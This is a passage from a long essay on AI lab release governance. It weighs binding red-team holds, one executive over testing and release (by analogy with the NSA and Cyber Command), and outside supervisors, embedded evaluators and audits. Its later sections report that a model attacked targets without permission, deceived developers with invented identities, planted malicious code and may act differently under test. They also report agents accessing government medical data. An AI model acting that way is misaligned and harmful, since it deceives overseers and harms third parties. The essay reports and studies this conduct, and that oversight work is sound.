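If the testers only advise and managers act on half the flags, the lab stops 4 dangerous releases and delays 4.5 safe ones on average. If managers must act on every flag, it stops 8 and delays 9. The ratio of false alarms to real ones is the same, so the choice depends on how much harm a failure does compared with a delay. On the figures used earlier, a serious failure does 50 units of harm and a month's delay does 5. Making the flags binding prevents four more failures, which would have done 200 units of harm, and delays 8.5 more releases (including the four dangerous ones), which does 42.5.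 Letting testers hold a release would still be worthwhile if a failure did only a little more than twice as much harm as a delay.

This assumes that managers act on flags at random. Managers with perfect judgement would act on the 8 correct flags and ignore the 9 false alarms, which would be better than a hold. Managers under deadline may well do worse than chance, because they have the most reason to dismiss the flags that would cause the longest delays.

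The model also assumes that testers will keep flagging as before once their flags are binding. They may not, because a head of product has more reason to pressure testers whose reports can cancel a launch than testers whose reports can be ignored. The table shows what happens if testers respond by raising fewer flags of both kinds.

| | Dangerous releases stopped | Dangerous releases launched despite a flag | Dangerous releases launched with no flag | Safe releases delayed |
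|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers heed half the flags | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Every flag binds | 8 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Every flag binds, testers raise half as many | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Every flag binds, testers raise a quarter as many | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2.25 |

If the testers raise half as many flags, they catch 40% of the dangerous releases, and a hold stops no more of them than advice did. Below 40%, it stops fewer. Even at 40%, the lab is worse off with the hold. Six dangerous models get out either way, but under advice four of those six have a written warning, so the staff who watch for abuse know what to look for.

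The break-even point is the share of flags that managers heed multiplied by the share of dangerous releases that testers flag when they only advise. If managers heed nine flags in ten, the break-even point rises to 72%, and mild pressure on the testers is enough to cancel the benefit of a hold. If managers heed one in four, it falls to 20%. A hold could therefore help most in labs where managers often ignore their testers, though those managers are also likely to push back hardest.

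It is hard to measure how strong this pressure would be, because there is no record of findings that nobody wrote down. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) simulated NASA's new technical authority 200 times under varying assumptions. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the others it lost credibility, accidents became frequent, and its overworked staff issued many waivers to keep the shuttle flying. These proportions depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they aren't odds for a real red team. Dulac and colleagues also noticed a weakness in NASA's actual plan. The warrant holders had protected budgets, but the engineers who supplied their analyses also worked for the projects they were analysing.

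NASA's recent record suggests that the pressure can outlast a reform. By 2024 NASA had had a technical authority for nearly two decades. That year, thrusters failed on the first crewed flight of Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built for NASA. The investigation blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", Michigan Public (2026) reported. Managers had also let the propulsion system operate outside its qualification limits, according to NASASpaceflight (2026), much as McDonald had complained about the boosters. NASA's wish to keep two companies flying crews had influenced discussions of risk. These findings don't show that engineers kept objections to themselves.

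### Designing a hold

Critics of holds worry about excessive caution, bargaining and accountability. The usual remedies are a list of grounds for a hold, a deadline, a way to escalate to a superior, and a signed override. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes most of these for AI labs. It would give the power to hold a release to a supervisor from outside the company, but the same rules could govern an internal red team.

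The imaginary lab might allow a hold on four grounds:

- A failure is more frequent than a limit the lab set in advance, or the tests can't show that it is below the limit.
- The lab hasn't run a test that it had said it would run.
- Someone changed the model or its safeguards after the tests.
- Two testers have independently reproduced a new failure that could cause serious harm.

With one success in 400 attempts and a limit of 0.1%, the red team can hold the release on the first ground. It files the finding and says what would end the hold, in this case about 3,000 attempts without a success. The head of product has two working days to agree or dispute it. If they can't settle the dispute, the chief executive must either keep the hold or sign an override by the end of the fifth day. An override states the residual risk (two or three people, perhaps twelve, with a password stealer) and the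 reason for accepting it, and the company's board gets a copy.

If the chief executive misses the deadline, the hold should continue. Otherwise anyone who wanted to launch could simply wait.

This largely answers the worry about over-caution. A false alarm now delays release by about a week, which counts as 1.25 units of harm if a month's delay counts as 5. When a failure would do 50 units of harm, a week's hold is worthwhile if it has more than a 2.5% chance of preventing one. The fourth ground is still open to abuse, because "serious harm" is a matter of judgement, but without it testers could not hold a release over the new kinds of failure that red teams exist to find. The override also creates a new reason for caution, because a chief executive who signs one and turns out to be wrong will be on record as having dismissed the warning. They may therefore leave a hold in place to protect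 themselves, which is also why a tester might file it.

Bargaining is harder to prevent. A red team could threaten a hold to win more staff, or drop one in exchange for a promise to fix the problem after launch. Hyde and colleagues describe something similar at NASA, where an engineer can file a "formal dissent" and take it up level by level to the head of the agency. One problem they list is that the mere threat of filing can delay a project's decisions. A lab can require every hold to cite a finding, and require the tester who made the finding to sign before anyone withdraws the hold. Under the second rule, Thiokol's managers would have needed Boisjoly's signature or an open decision to overrule him. But no rule can control what people say to each other before anyone files anything, so the objection about bargaining still stands, as does the worry about pressure on testers.

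The accountability objection is that testers would have power without having to answer for it. The signed override answers this objection for launches that go ahead despite a hold. When there is no hold, the executive who approves the release is responsible, as long as nobody treats the testers' silence as approval. To prevent that misreading, the lab could avoid asking testers to certify that a model is safe. Microsoft, by contrast, requires a security sign-off before its software ships.

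Testers are much harder to hold to account for stopping a safe model. If the lab fixes a model before launch, nobody learns whether the original would have hurt anyone. Cases where the lab overrides the testers offer some evidence, because those models are released with the flaw the testers warned about. But a lab may have only a few such cases, and one year without harm proves little.

Overrides can also become routine, as the thousands of waivers issued for the shuttle show, though a chief executive can probably read 17 holds in every 100 releases with care. An expiry date on each override and a published count of overrides would help. A lab that reported no overrides would also need to explain why. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact", and suggest testing it under independent observation.

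The hardest problem is choosing which superior should rule on a hold. Griffin was responsible for both the crew's safety and finishing the space station on time. A chief executive who rules on holds is likewise responsible for both the red team's work and the launch date.

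## The case for one head over both functions: the NSA and Cyber Command debate

Griffin's double responsibility could also be a reason to let him decide. Someone responsible for both the crew and the space station bears the consequences of a mistake about either. By that reasoning, a lab should put one executive in charge of both the red team and the release, and let that executive settle disputes between the two.

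The US government has argued about a similar arrangement for more than fifteen years. Since 2010 one officer has led both the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications and networks, and US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks. Officials call this the "dual-hat".

### Spying on a network or disrupting it

Suppose NSA hackers have got into the network of a foreign air-defence force. As long as nobody there notices, the agency can read the force's messages for months. Cyber Command could use the same access to shut down the radars for a night, but the foreign engineers would then hunt for the intruders and probably lock them out. An officer who leads both organisations can directly weigh the night of disruption against the months of lost intelligence, though the most serious operations need approval from further up.

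According to Michael Hayden, a former NSA director quoted in a Cipher Brief essay, spying on a network and attacking it take the same skills and technology, but US law treats them differently and allows the NSA only to spy. The government therefore created Cyber Command, which could use the NSA's experts and tools under military authority. It put the new command beside the NSA at Fort Meade, Maryland, under the same leader. MeriTalk notes that the government meant this arrangement to be temporary.

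### What supporters say

Supporters of a single head talk most about speed. General Joshua Rudd, who has held both posts since March 2026, told the Senate that April that he could "make and execute decisions at the speed of war" (*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026). His acting predecessor, Lieutenant General William Hartman, credited the dual-hat with "speed and agility and unity of effort" (Breaking Defense, *Acting CYBERCOM chief says dual-hat NSA role key to ‘speed’ in cyberspace*). Speed matters more than it used to. When General Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, took over both organisations in 2018, intruders needed hours to spread through a network after breaking in. By 2025 the average was 29 minutes (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*).

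A shared leader can also see both sides of a dispute. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the arrangement "provides the ability to look across both organizations", as quoted in The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader as officials shelve plan* (2025). Hartman added that it "forces leaders across the organization to collaborate". This is the best argument for one head at a lab, because an executive in charge of both teams would hear from the testers, who know the attacks, and from the head of product, who knows the customers.

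The two organisations also share people, tools and intelligence. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told Axios that separating them could be "disastrous" and that the government would reverse the decision, "but probably only after an intelligence failure" (*How firing the NSA leader could lead to Cyber Command's split*).

Hartman, Rudd and Nakasone all held the job they were defending, so they had some interest in the answer. But Admiral Michael Rogers, who led both organisations before Nakasone, thought that "the right answer in the long term is to separate the two". Outsiders can't easily check how much time the dual-hat saves, because the operations that would show it are mostly secret.

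### What critics say

Critics agree that a shared leader may favour one mission but disagree about which. Some told Axios that Cyber Command attacks too rarely because its leader fears exposing the NSA's spying. Jason Healey, a scholar at Columbia University, said that spies "don't want to get caught", whereas a military operation is about getting "involved with the adversaries". The Record reports that other critics think Cyber Command hoards resources that belong to the NSA. Both complaints could be true, since one is about operations and the other about resources.

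The disagreement also points to a problem with having one head. If two leaders disagree about an operation, they have to take the dispute to a superior, and both have reason to put their case in writing. A single leader can settle the same question without telling anyone about it. At a lab, an executive in charge of both teams could dismiss a finding without the board ever learning that the red team had wanted another month.

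Many critics think the job is too big. Senior defence and intelligence officials worried in 2016 that one person couldn't manage both organisations effectively, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA elevates Cyber Command* (2016). The Cipher Brief's essay also says that "two large bureaucracies is one too many for anyone", but argues that concentration of power is a better reason to split them. Its hypothetical example is a Pacific commander who plans military operations against China, runs the spying on China, is the main source of information about the Chinese threat, and can decide which of that information is secret. A president who relied on this commander would hear only one view. The essay argues that presidents should have several independent advisers on cyberspace, "all the better if they disagree".

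That argument applies quite directly to labs. An executive who runs both testing and release can influence both what the chief executive knows about the model and what happens to it. An executive who wants to launch might report that the red team's attack succeeded in 0.25% of attempts and omit that someone who tried 100 times would have a 22% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why the split never came

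In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about NSA surveillance, President Obama appointed the President's Review Group to examine it. The group recommended different leaders for the NSA and Cyber Command. It considered spying and combat complementary but distinct, and pointed out that standard military doctrine doesn't put intelligence staff in control of combat. The NSA could support Cyber Command from outside, as it had supported the regional command that fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. The group also wanted the president to consider a civilian as the next NSA director.

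The White House decided against separate heads for the NSA and Cyber Command before it had the review group's final report, according to emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016). The Hill's *NSA director to retain cyber war powers* quotes a spokeswoman who called having one head "the most effective approach to accomplishing both agencies' missions". The decision also meant that the next NSA director would be a military officer.

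Three years later Obama had changed his mind. In his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017* (2016), he wrote that the dual-hat arrangement had suited a "fledgling" Cyber Command, which had since matured. He wanted separate leaders who could each concentrate on one mission. He also wanted the two organisations to keep sharing capabilities and the NSA to support Cyber Command during a transition.

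The act he was signing made this harder by barring the defence secretary from ending the dual-hat unless the secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs jointly certified that a split wouldn't pose unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's military effectiveness. According to MeriTalk's summary, Congress also required that each organisation have its own strong command-and-control systems and have adequate tools and weapons, and that Cyber Command be able to develop or buy what it needed by itself.

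These conditions are somewhat lopsided. As Obama described it, the certification concerns the harm a split might do to Cyber Command, and nobody has to certify that keeping one head is good for the NSA. The conditions may also be hard to meet while the dual-hat arrangement lasts, because a command that can borrow the NSA's tools has less reason to build its own.

Late in 2020, the first Trump administration drew up a plan to split the leadership of the NSA and Cyber Command, and some members of Congress objected immediately and forcefully, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump’s cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he’ll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA dual-hat* (2026). The attempt failed. According to Nakasone, a 2022 review under President Biden found "substantial benefits" and "compelling evidence for retaining the existing structure". That December, Congress ordered another study, due by June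 2024. It was to assess, among other things, whether having one person in both jobs helps each organisation, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* (2022).

Trump's advisers were preparing a new proposal for a split before his second term began. In April 2025 Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who led both organisations, and Haugh's civilian deputy at the NSA, Wendy Noble. The administration gave no explanation. Many people expected a split to follow, because no permanent leader remained to move aside. About five months later, however, The Record reported that the administration had quietly dropped the idea. Its sources said that senior officials expected to need up to three years to dismantle the arrangement and another three to put the organisations fully back together, and that they were also pleased with Hartman's work as acting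 head. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still called the matter "something we reserve the right to review".

Trump eventually passed over Hartman and nominated Rudd, who had little direct experience of cyberspace, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* (2026) noted. At his hearing in January 2026, Rudd supported the dual-hat arrangement but promised to "assess continuously" whether it was the best way to lead both organizations. By then Congress had barred the Pentagon from spending money to change the powers of Cyber Command's head, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

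Rudd still held both posts in September 2026, when he was reorganising the NSA into five "mission centers". Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, wrote that it was unclear how this would change the agency's relationship with Cyber Command. In August, the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) still called the dual-hat a "perennial question".

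The dual-hat's long survival is therefore only weak evidence that it works well. In 2025 an administration that had wanted to end it kept it largely because ending it would take too long. A young lab could get stuck in the same way if it puts one executive over testing and release because it has only 40 staff. The two teams would come to share tools, budgets and people, and by the time the lab has 4,000 staff, splitting them may look too disruptive to attempt.

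Sharing a head also means that one dismissal can disrupt both organisations. When Trump removed Haugh, both went without a permanent leader for about eleven months. Similarly, anyone who wanted to weaken a lab's red team would only need to replace the shared executive, and could describe it as a change in product leadership. If the red team had its own head, dismissing that person just before a launch would at least look suspicious.

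### Keeping a software flaw or having it fixed

The NSA faces a choice more like a lab's when its hackers discover a flaw in software that ordinary people also use. The agency can tell the software's maker, who can then fix the flaw and protect everyone, including the people the agency spies on. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it, but anybody else who finds the flaw can use it too. Security experts call this a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

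In 2013 the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate protected military and other government systems, while other NSA staff broke into foreign ones. The President's Review Group warned that staff who found a way into a system "may be reluctant to have a patch that blocks their own access". It also noted that a successful break-in produces new intelligence that senior managers can see, whereas steady defensive work offers fewer dramatic successes. A director in charge of both might therefore favour offence without meaning to. Lab executives could easily favour release in the same way, because a delayed launch is much more visible than the password theft it prevents.

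The group recommended turning the directorate into a separate agency, outside the intelligence chain of command. The NSA instead tried to merge offence and defence in a reorganisation called NSA21, which it began about a decade ago. Matishak reports that many current and former officials now consider the merger a failure because it created bureaucratic confusion. They may be right, but that doesn't show that defence suffered, as the review group had feared it would.

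The group wanted the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, to run a regular interagency review of zero-days. The government would normally have flaws fixed quickly. It could briefly keep one for important intelligence work, but only after senior officials from all the relevant departments had reviewed the case.

The government has a process of this kind, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the White House published its charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret. If other agencies with a stake disagree, a board of agencies discusses the case and votes if it can't reach a consensus. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to the National Security Council. The board includes the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, which have more reason than the NSA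 to care about companies that run the faulty software. At least once a year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret.

The NSA has considerable influence over this process. It provides the secretariat, and it and Cyber Command both take part, so one officer leads two of the participants. Agencies also can't discuss a flaw that its finder hasn't submitted. But the NSA's director can't decide alone to keep a flaw secret because the agency finds it useful, since people who don't work for the director can object and appeal.

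The yearly review is important because the danger grows the longer the government keeps a flaw. If there were a 10% chance each year that somebody hostile would find or steal it, the chance that this had happened would be 27% after three years and 41% after five. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an attack on Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for years. A month later other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, but many machines still didn't have it.

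A lab that launches with an open finding takes a similar risk, although its red team looks for flaws in order to get them fixed, while the people who find flaws at the NSA often want to leave them open. An executive in charge of both testing and release still has much the same choice as the NSA's director. Leaving the flaw alone benefits the organisation now, and most of the harm would fall on other people, perhaps years later.

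The imaginary lab could copy the useful parts of the government's process. The red team would show its one success in 400 attempts to the lawyers, the staff who track abuse and the people who deal with customers before anyone decided whether to launch. Any of them could take a disagreement to the chief executive. If the lab launched anyway, the same group would review the finding after a fixed period, when it would know more about how many people had tried the attack.

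### Where the comparison breaks down

A red team attacks a model to see whether it is safe to release, but neither the NSA nor Cyber Command tests the other's work in this way. When the NSA objects to an operation, it is often protecting its own access to a network, whereas red-teamers who object to a launch have no comparable interest to protect.

The public debate over the dual-hat is mostly about speed, resources and access, so it offers little evidence on whether testers soften their findings to please a boss who wants to launch. An NSA analyst whose director also wanted to attack a network might feel similar pressure, and the Cipher Brief's essay raises concerns about intelligence officers who make policy. The US military has separate red teams that test its systems. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, the defence secretary must give Congress a certification before eliminating certain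 red teams that support operational tests, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The two cases also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. The government Rudd works for loses intelligence if he wrongly gives up the NSA's access to a network, and military advantage if he wrongly spares the network. A lab that wrongly delays a model loses revenue, but people outside the lab bear most of the harm from a wrong release.

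The argument from speed also applies poorly to labs. An enemy can force Cyber Command to act within minutes, but a lab chooses its own launch date. On the earlier figures, holding 17 of every 100 releases for a week causes about 21 units of harm in total. A shared executive who settled every dispute in an afternoon would prevent nearly all of that harm, but one extra dangerous launch in every 235 releases, at 50 units each, would cancel that benefit.

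Speed matters much more after release. If thieves start using a disguised request on a live model overnight, someone needs the power to tighten the filter without waiting for two departments to agree. A lab could sensibly give one person control over that response and still keep testing separate from the release decision before launch.

### How high up the two chains should meet

In every organisation, testing and release report to the same person or body at some level, even if only the chief executive or the board. If the NSA and Cyber Command had been split, both would still have belonged to the Defense Department, and their leaders would have taken their disputes to the defence secretary. A lab therefore has to decide how far up the red team and the product team should first share a boss.

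Moving that point higher helps only if the person there weighs harm and delay more fairly. Using the earlier figures, a month's delay is worthwhile whenever the risk of a serious failure is above 10%. Someone who feels a share *d* of the loss from delay and a share *h* of the harm from failure will launch at any risk below 10% × *d*/*h*.

| Who decides | Share of delay felt | Share of harm felt | Launches at any risk below |
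|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product | All | One fifth | 50% |
| Shared head who notices delays more than harms | All | Half | 20% |
| Shared head who feels both in full | All | All | 10% |
| Board member with a small stake in each | One tenth | One tenth | 10% |
| Tester who would take the blame | One tenth | All | 1% |

Supporters of a single head assume a leader who fully weighs both delays and harm, and such a leader would choose well. The review group's remark about visible and invisible successes suggests that many real leaders would notice delays more than harm. A lab could reduce this imbalance by judging the executive on harm that users report as well as on launches. Without such a change, a chief executive whose bonus depends on launches may decide no better than the head of product.

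The number of managers between the tester and the shared boss also matters. If three managers in a row each pass on 80% of the serious disputes that reach them, only 51% reach the boss, who might think the lab has half as many problems as it does. NASA's top launch officials were in that position the night before the Challenger launch. A red team whose leader reports directly to the chief executive has fewer managers to get past.

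Placing the shared head higher up also has drawbacks. A chief executive has less time than the managers below and knows less about any particular model. If every disagreement about a grading scale went to the chief executive, the important ones would get less attention. Testers and builders can settle most disputes over grading themselves, provided the red team can escalate any finding if it isn't satisfied.

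Two organisations can have separate leaders and still share tools and staff. The Cipher Brief's essay proposed splitting the leadership of the NSA and Cyber Command first and the shared teams later, though it expected the two leaders to fight over resources. The review group wanted to separate offence and defence, but it accepted that people learn by doing both and said the two sides must keep working together. Similarly, a lab's red-teamers need to understand how the builders made the model, and the builders learn a lot from watching someone break it. The two teams can share computers and swap staff for a few months at a time while reporting to different people.

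At a large lab, it therefore looks better for research and safety to report separately to the chief executive than for one vice president to run both, although some lab executives do hold both roles. A lab with 40 staff may have no choice but to put one person over both, since its chief executive probably runs releases personally. The red team there would need some way to reach the board, because its boss is also the person who wants to launch.

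## The case for taking the decision outside the company

In every arrangement described so far, someone who works for the company settles a dispute over a launch. The red team can report to the chief executive, and the chief executive to the board, but all of them gain when the company sells its model. Some critics conclude that whether the red team or the chief executive decides matters less than that both work for the same company. They want someone outside it to have the power to stop a launch.

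Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. The article appeared in the newsletter Transformer after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on alignment tests. Jackson thought the cancellation was probably right but found it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one deciding. Some of the reasons concern OpenAI itself, which had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. The main reason is competitive pressure, which affects any lab. Users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic, and labs that are behind have large incentives to launch despite safety concerns.

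The cancellation shows that a seller can sometimes stop itself. Jackson's complaint that the public has to rely on OpenAI and its competitors to keep doing so still stands. But that complaint supports only an outside veto, which is a narrower power than Jackson asks for. A company can withdraw its own product without permission, and no outsider needs to order a launch.

### A supervisor inside the lab

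In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how such a veto might work. A team of outsiders would be based inside each lab, with an employee's access to its systems. The proposal is modeled on bank supervision, which they think works for three reasons. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor who annoys it. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order. And at the final stage, the supervisor can act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

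At an AI lab, the supervisor's pay would come from a fund that all the participating labs contribute to and an independent body administers. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and the lab couldn't dismiss them. They could stop only the actions on a short, published list. The paper suggests three entries: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment).

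Suppose the imaginary lab's model is above the capability level. The supervisor sees that the repaired model still gave in once in 400 attempts and that nobody has shown the rate to be below the lab's 0.1% limit. The supervisor takes this to a named senior person at the lab, then to the board, then to the independent body, each of which has a fixed time to respond. If the launch date comes first, the supervisor can order a short emergency stop, which only the independent body can extend. The head of product can't retaliate by cutting the supervisor's staff, the way Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's test office.

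The paper does not specify who, if anyone, could override the supervisor. Each lab would publish a map showing who holds each power and who can override it. If the chief executive could override the supervisor, the supervisor would have only a hold rather than a veto.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think a contract could establish all this without a new law. They cite New York's banks, which supervised one another through a clearing house before the United States had a central bank. The clearing house could suspend or expel a member. But a lab can leave a contract, and it has most reason to leave when the supervisor stops something valuable. The researchers concede this and expect that lasting supervision will need legislation. They would also delay the stops on training and release until a set number of labs had signed, so that the first to sign didn't fall behind. For now they ask labs only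 to publish information about how they decide, which wouldn't by itself stop any training or release.

A supervisor may also fail to use the powers it has. The Swiss regulator FINMA had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some interest in labs adopting such a system.

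### Evaluators with access but no veto

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. These "embedded" evaluators would work inside the lab, check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents, but they would not be able to stop a launch.

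Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator on 18 September. A month later, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

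OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) collects many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce details its own conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Lab | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | New models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
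| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Publishes its results, subject to some redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid, nothing published on internal-only models |
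| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's outside evaluators get much less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more than the two sides first agreed on. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the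 relationships.

The evaluators did win the important right to tell the public if OpenAI refuses access or removes evidence, and how that affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This stops an executive from hiding a bad result from the board, which was one of the dangers of putting one person in charge of both testing and release.

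METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's report on the danger that AI will speed up AI research, along with much other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Outsiders without that access could hardly have made this judgement, and Anthropic didn't prevent METR from publishing it. However, the review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed. A supervisor with a veto could have stopped Anthropic from taking its next step until it had settled whether the models had crossed the threshold.

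Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it had too few staff, its people had close social ties to the labs, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The November review is some evidence that those ties don't stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public, but it doesn't address whether Anthropic could revoke METR's authority.

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and other experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, sets out five conditions. Evaluators should be independent, come from several organisations with different expertise, and be open about their methods and findings. They should also be protected from retaliation by the lab and have the same access as a highly privileged employee. None of the conditions gives evaluators the power to stop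 a launch, so a lab could meet all five and still ignore every finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in a lab's decisions.

The letter also asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the lab. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that the letter came out on the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government money would be better than its own but says neither exists yet.

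### Audits that customers could insist on

A failed audit could put pressure on a lab even if the auditor couldn't block a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors with access to confidential information check labs' claims about safety and security and publish their conclusions. If governments refused to buy from labs that hadn't passed an audit, or insurers refused to cover them, a lab that failed would lose sales or insurance.

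The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which the leading labs should reach soon, looks at the whole organisation and relies less on what the company tells the auditor. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the lab. Brundage and colleagues say nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels. So an auditor who approves a lab still has to trust some of what it says.

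Labs might also look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. It could have penalised the assessors of Microsoft's GCC High, who reportedly kept their doubts out of their official reports.

### What governments can already do

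Government institutes test models but can't block a release. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, depend largely on labs' cooperation to test models before release. On 28 September 2026, the UK institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Jackson recounts that in simulations, the model attacked targets without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. It invented identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, was still concerned, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

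The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model, and require the lab to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale in Europe or order the lab to withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine labs that don't comply.

This power differs from a licence because a lab can launch without the Commission's approval. If the imaginary lab released its model on Monday, password thieves could use it while the Commission learned of the problem, asked for evidence and perhaps ran its own tests. A late order would still do some good unless the lab had published the weights. The order would apply only in Europe, although a lab might withdraw the model elsewhere too, to avoid explaining to American customers why Europeans can't have it.

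### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

Even an outside body that must approve every product can lose much of its control to the maker. A new American airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design, so the FAA has the kind of veto that Jackson wants for AI. But it has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and the law lets it delegate checks to people who work for the manufacturer. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed the staff who did these checks for the FAA.

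While the FAA was certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, it passed more and more of the work to this group. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it act on a single sensor's reading. Key FAA staff later told investigators they hadn't known about the change. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

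Rosenbacke and colleagues use the case as a warning about supervisors who are independent only on paper. The FAA still had its veto. But it needed help, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, so each decision to delegate to them probably looked sensible by itself. By the end, the FAA was approving a design it didn't fully understand.

A regulator can hand work back to the company even after a reform. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificate for each new MAX, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation the next year. In September 2025 the FAA allowed Boeing to issue some of those certificates again. That may be reasonable, since airliners stayed very safe through decades of delegation. The MAX case suggests that an outside body needs enough of its own experts to notice when the maker has changed something important, not that aviation would be safer without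 the FAA. An AI regulator that had to ask a lab's engineers to run its tests would depend on the lab from the start, roughly as the FAA came to depend on Boeing.

### What could go wrong with an outside veto

Experts are scarce in AI too. METR assesses models at Anthropic and OpenAI, works with the UK institute, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies provide the access and computing credits it needs, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states. If METR misses something, several of the bodies that should catch it may miss it as well.

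More staff wouldn't solve all of this, because for some risks nobody knows what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. There is no settled method for finding out whether a model might try to escape human control, and a lab's training may have taught the model only to do well on the tests. An outside body would have to make up its own standard for that risk, just as a red team would, but not for failures that testers can count.

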